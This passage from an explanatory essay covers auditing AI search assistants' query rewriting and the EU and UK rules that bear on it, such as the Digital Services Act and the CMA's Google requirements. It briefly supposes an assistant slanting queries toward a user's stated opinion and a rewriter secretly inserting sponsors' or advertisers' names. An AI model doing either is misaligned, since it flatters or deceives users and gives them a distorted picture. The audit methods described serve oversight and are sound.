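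Raters can score stance on Leung and Urminsky's seven-point scale, which runs from 1 for a query about risks to 7 for one about benefits. In an invented example, the queries average 3.4 for the baseline, 2.9 for the worried version and 5.1 for the reassured one. The baseline is just below the midpoint of 4, so the assistant leans slightly towards risks by itself. The 2.2-point gap between the other two versions shows how far it follows the user's opinion. Auditors should rate a fan-out as a set, because one query about risks and one about benefits are balanced together even though each is narrow.

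Source overlap is easy to misread without repeated runs. In the brand audit by Monaco and colleagues, most of the difference in sources between personas also appeared between identical requests. Auditors should therefore measure the overlap between repeats of one version of a request, and count as an effect only how far the overlap between two versions falls below it.

The number of runs also determines how small an effect the audit can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one-sided searches from 20% to 30%, auditors would need about 290 independent runs of each version. Running thirty questions ten times each would give roughly that many, but runs of the same question tend to produce similar results, so adding questions is better than adding runs per question.

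A difference between versions can be appropriate. Someone with severe hypertension, for example, should get different queries than a healthy person would. A balanced set of queries can also be wrong, such as when someone asks whether to suck the venom out of a snakebite. The audit shows what the assistant responds to, but people still have to decide whether it should respond that way.

Auditors need the query logs because they can't tell from the answer and its sources which step caused a slant. A study might be missing because the query didn't cover it, the search engine ranked it low, or the model read it and left it out. Researchers can currently get queries from some developer interfaces, but these may lack the instructions that a company gives its consumer app. Browser tools for collecting queries can stop working overnight, as happened with ChatGPT in August 2026. A company could solve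 both problems by giving auditors complete logs for test accounts in the real product, without exposing any customer's private searches.

### What European law requires

The main EU law on the subject is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under this law (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. The additional duties do not yet apply in early December 2026, because OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet them.

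A service counts as a search engine under this law only if it can search "in principle, all websites". The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can do this but can also answer without searching. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering ChatGPT's page retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could still count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

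A chat model writes the query only to run a search, so an assessment of the search function could hardly leave out query rewriting. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess risks to elections, public health and media pluralism, among others. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks, and independent auditors must check its compliance. These duties give OpenAI a reason to examine its rewriter, but they don't require it to show users the rewritten queries.

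Researchers may benefit sooner than users. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study these risks, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate Google's AI Overviews. A request for query logs from test accounts seems to fit the same purpose. Article 40(12) gives other researchers access to data publicly accessible on a service's interface. This easier route is unlikely to cover queries that ChatGPT doesn't show users, which would leave many researchers without access to them.

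The law may also affect the use of memory. According to a European Parliament summary, very large search engines must offer a way of recommending content without profiling. If regulators decide that this rule covers queries written from stored personal details, users would be entitled to a search that doesn't use those details. ChatGPT's existing memory switch might be enough to comply.

Since February 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Secretly adding a sponsor's name to a search for running shoes would be deceptive, but getting someone to buy a different pair probably wouldn't count as significant harm. The Act also requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, a duty scheduled for August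 2026, but this wouldn't show users what the assistant searched for.

### What the UK requires of Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has imposed rules on Google's search services. The rules mention AI Overviews and AI Mode by name but don't apply to ChatGPT. The fair ranking rule, set out in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 17 June 2026, takes effect on 17 December 2026.

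Under this rule, Google must publish "sufficient information about how it undertakes" the ranking and presentation of unpaid results. It must give at least 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. Google could satisfy the duty to publish information with a general explanation, such as that AI Mode splits questions into subtopics, without revealing any individual query. A user who typed "nuclear energy is good" would still not know whether AI Mode had searched for "nuclear energy pros and cons".

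Another part of the rule could constrain rewriting more directly. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to use objective criteria in "any decision related to" ranking and presentation, and to ignore whether a publisher advertises with it. A rewriter that favoured advertisers by adding their names to queries would arguably break this rule, even if the ranking formula treated every page alike. The notice doesn't mention rewriting, so the CMA would have to decide whether rewriting a query counts as a decision related to ranking or presentation. The rule exempts tests on a small share of UK searches before Google launches a feature.

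A second UK rule protects publishers. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, according to SISTRIX's *Google must report AI search data in UK*. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists the figures Google must provide, including how often a publisher's pages appear in AI features and how often people click them. Google can combine these figures across AI Overviews and AI Mode. A newspaper could therefore learn that its pages had become less visible, but not whether a change in the queries was the cause.

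The CMA has also made Google's voluntary tool for exporting personal data a legal requirement. Users could share their exported search records with researchers, but the records would help an audit only if they included the queries Google's AI wrote as well as the words users typed.

A legal duty to show queries would go further than any of these rules, but it might be easier to meet than a duty to explain ranking, which is complicated and partly secret. A query is a line of text that the company already has, and Microsoft already displays it in Copilot's chat. The main drawback is that marketers could write pages to match the queries. But marketers already collect queries with browser tools and developer interfaces, while most users never see the queries their own questions produced.
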